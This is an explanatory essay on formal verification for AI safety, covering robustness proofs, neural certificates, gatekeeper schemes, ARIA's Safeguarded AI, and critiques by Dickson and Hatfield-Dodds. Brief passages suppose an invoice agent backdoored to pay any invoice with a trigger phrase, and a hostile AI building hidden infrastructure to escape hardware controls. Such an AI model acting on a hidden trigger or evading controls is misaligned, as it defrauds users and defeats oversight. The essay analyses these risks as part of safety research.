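The puzzle is to find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". To build the network, give each statement an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The network then adds up penalties:

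- For each input x, it adds x − 2 × max(0, x − ½). This is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
- For the condition "A or B or not C", it adds max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is zero only if the condition is true.

Penalties are never negative, so the total is zero only at a solution. The network answers "solved" when the total is zero and "unsolved" otherwise. When every input is ½, it answers "unsolved", and every permitted input lies within ½ of that point. The network is therefore robust there, with ε = ½, exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that could quickly check the robustness of any network could also quickly solve any such puzzle, which nobody knows how to do.

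Practical networks are not built to encode puzzles, so verifiers often do much better than the worst case, but size is still a problem. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, was far larger than anything verification tools could usefully handle.

Hatfield-Dodds also warned against proofs that treat a computer's floating-point numbers as exact. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. This makes (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 equal 0, while 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) equals 1. Two processors that add the same terms in a different order can get different answers from one network. He called conclusions based on exact arithmetic "completely irrelevant", which is an overstatement.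 In the tiny network above, y is at least 0.4, and a rounding error of a millionth could not change the answer. But a proof has to include that margin, and rounding errors can build up over many layers.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) named soundness, precision and scalability as the new difficulties. Ignoring rounding makes a proof unsound, estimating ranges too loosely makes it imprecise, and splitting it into too many cases stops it from scaling.

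### What robustness leaves out

A network is robust at a point if it gives the same output for all nearby inputs, even if that output is wrong. A network that outputs "stop" for every input is therefore robust at every point.

Even where the answer is right, the proof covers very few possible inputs. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a region with ε = 0.1 around one image contains at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images, or about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸. Proofs for 10,000 test images would raise that to about one part in 10⁵⁴⁴. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would produce. However, moving the object in a test image a few pixels to the left will usually produce an image outside every region.

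For text, it is unclear which inputs should get the same answer. "Pay £100" and "Pay £900" differ by one character, and an agent that treated them alike would be dangerous. A researcher could choose changes that ought not to matter, such as common spelling mistakes, and prove that the invoice agent ignores them in every test invoice. The agent might still pay a fraudster whose invoice resembles none of the tests. Training might also have made it pay any invoice that contains a certain phrase, and every robustness proof will still succeed if none of the inputs they cover contains that phrase.

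A stronger proof would need a specification that covers all invoices, but nobody can define a genuine invoice by the characters it contains. Companies train networks for such tasks largely because nobody can write down the rule, and faster verifiers would not provide one.

### A network inside a control loop

The prospects are better when a network controls something simple enough to describe completely. Suppose a network controls the heating and cooling in a room, and x is the number of degrees above the target temperature. Each minute the network changes the temperature by

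u(x) = max(0, −x − 1) − max(0, x − 1)

and draughts change it by up to half a degree in either direction. The claim is that a room that starts within 1.5 degrees of the target stays there for ever.

If x is between −1 and 1 degrees, the network does nothing, and a draught can move x no further than −1.5 or 1.5. If x is between 1 and 1.5, the network brings it down to 1, and the draught leaves it between 0.5 and 1.5. The same argument applies when x is between −1.5 and −1. It is therefore an invariant that x stays between −1.5 and 1.5. The verifier has to check the network over only one range of inputs, and the result covers its behaviour indefinitely.

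Finding such an invariant is much harder for a power grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann suggests training a neural network to find one. The result is a "neural certificate", a compact mathematical object that implies the desired property and is far easier to check than to find. People would not have to trust the network that found it, just as they don't have to trust an AI agent whose proof Rocq has checked.

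A proof's guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. If the proof assumes a limit on draughts, for example, an open window in winter could let in more air than that.

### Provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

Two proposals would extend this kind of reasoning to the most powerful AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to build it so that it provably satisfies requirements set by humans. They expected this to become feasible soon because AI would help with verification and with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. If researchers could recover that algorithm as an ordinary program, they could try to verify the program instead of the network's weights.

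David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

In the heating example, the world model is the rule about the room and its draughts, the specification is the limit of 1.5 degrees, and the verifier checks the range. Larger systems need probabilities. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. An AI that manages a power grid might then have to prove that each plan does not raise the risk of a blackout. A separate checking system, called a gatekeeper, would reject any plan without a valid proof, so the AI that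 wrote the plan could remain unverified.

A small proved probability can give a false sense of precision, because the world model may be wrong. In general,

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong.

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is accurate, but engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. They can then guarantee only that the overall chance of harm is at most about 1 per cent. Improving the model could lower that limit far more than improving the proof.

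The British programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research. It has changed direction since it began in mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, who directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. AI had also advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency took £18 million meant for adapting AI models and put it into tools for modelling and proof.

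The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is a retreat from the hope of putting powerful AI behind gatekeepers everywhere. A verified web server is useful even if no AI company agrees to use a gatekeeper, because it protects against attacks by anyone's AI. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its tool-building work was fully funded by May, but ARIA still had money to allocate for applications.

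### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that neither proposal will produce strong guarantees against serious AI threats in the near term. His basic objection, which resembles Fetzer's, is that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to exclude internal faults in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites puts software at about 20 per cent of the total risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

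Most of the threats that concern people also involve systems far too complex to model. Dickson considers a proposal to prove that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything harmful. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so even one year would require nearly 10¹⁸ times as much simulation, without counting the interactions between cells or the greater complexity of human cells.

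The simulation would also need accurate data about its starting point. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

A reply published with the essay accuses Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than the one his opponents made. It quotes a narrower example, a machine that provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens. That requires no simulated bodies. The specification could be:

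For every sequence the machine produces, no sequence on the list of banned pathogens occurs in it.

Never making a sequence on the list is a property of the machine's software and hardware, much like properties people have already proved about other programs. Proving it would not stop the machine from making a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. Dickson's argument against proofs of harmlessness is convincing, but it does not apply to a proof that the machine won't make the listed sequences.

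For other threats, a useful list is hard to think of. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone publishes it out of context, so the chatbot's output alone does not determine whether it misinforms. The world model would have to include whoever reads the output and what they do with it.

He also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The circuit board might have a defect or a hidden back door, and a user who reaches a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is answering. He concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann also considers this an open problem. She suggests that secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people check a claim without seeing the private data behind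 it, might help but need more work.

### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but argued that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with the proof in mind. The seL4 team did this when it kept interrupts out of most kernel operations.

He also disputed the claim that science has no complete rules for the physical world. He said that physicists have equations that cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own simpler models and rules for safe design. Critics answered that knowing the equations is different from being able to use them. Nobody calculates how water freezes from particle physics alone. Scientists rely on measurements to choose approximations, and an approximation that works for optical fibres is no use for friction.

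This disagreement matters less for engineered objects than for living ones. A chip designer can choose predictable components and leave generous margins for whatever the model omits, whereas nobody can redesign the human body to make a virus easier to model, or readers to make misinformation easier to define.

Omohundro's own aim was closer to chip design. He said he wanted to secure infrastructure against attacks by AI, including software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. Provable controls on that hardware could limit an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself, but they would not prove that the AI has good intentions. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem and that the risk would be highest in the years before everyone used verified systems.

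Both men expected AI to improve at proving theorems. Omohundro cited experts who thought it would match a human with a doctorate by 2026, and he believed this would make many safety applications possible. The proofs about xv6 and Signal support his view for software. Dickson argued that AI would help less with the earlier stages, modelling and specification. The same proofs are weaker evidence against Dickson, because the people who directed them still had to design or review the specifications, and neither proof needed a model of a living thing.

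### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its supporters overstate what it can do for AI safety. He objects that a scheme with a world model, a specification and a verifier only replaces the question of whether an AI is safe with the question of whether the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

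The usual defence of verification, that assumptions can be easier to test than the system itself, applies here too. A thermometer can test the rule about draughts, but there is no test that simple for a network with a billion weights. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people inspect them. The defence answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection where the world model is short and testable. For an agent that deals with millions of strangers, the world model might be as hard to check as the network.

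A different proposal is to have AI write verified software and let that software do the work. Hatfield-Dodds supports this but doubts that it can replace safety research on general AI, for two reasons. Handwritten rules are unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will go on using trained networks. And an AI that only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a loop:

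```
repeat
    action := ask the AI for the best next step
    carry out action
```

Proving that this loop has no bugs would be easy, but the result would reveal nothing about the actions.

### A program that a safe system cannot judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. The result depends on strict definitions of all three words:

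- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

One of the problems they consider is deciding whether a program always finishes. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for simplicity that it always gives an answer, and gives the same one each time. Now consider this program, G:

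```
if A answers "G always finishes" then
    loop for ever
else
    stop
```

If A answered that G always finishes, G would loop forever and the answer would be false. A safe system makes no false claims, so A never gives that answer, and G therefore finishes. A human who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G always finishes. Since A can't give that answer, A is not an AGI.

A cannot avoid this problem by following the same reasoning, because giving the correct answer would make that answer incorrect. The human's argument depends on trusting that A is safe, since someone unsure of this could not rule out that A gives the wrong answer and G loops.

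The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or may never answer. In that version, the program receives a written record of a run instead of running A itself. It checks that A could have taken each step, which always takes a finite time. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network. They also find a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, where "safe" means that about 90 per cent of the programs given a 90 per cent chance of finishing do finish.

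The theorem shows less than the paper's title might suggest. Under its definition, a system falls short of AGI if it fails on a single problem, even one designed around that system. A second AI that assumes A is safe can correctly judge the program G, although there will be another program that it can't judge. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans can outdo every AI system, and they accept that practical uses may rely on weaker definitions.

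The theorem also doesn't concern harm in the ordinary sense. A system that makes only true claims could still help someone commit a crime, and a system that sometimes makes mistakes about contrived programs could be harmless. A gatekeeper can be safe in the theorem's sense and still be useful, since it can approve only programs that come with a proof and reject all the others, including G, which nobody needs to run.

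The US standards agency NIST (2026) has also announced a proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI. NIST says the proof supports a security model in which operators keep monitoring and updating their AI systems.
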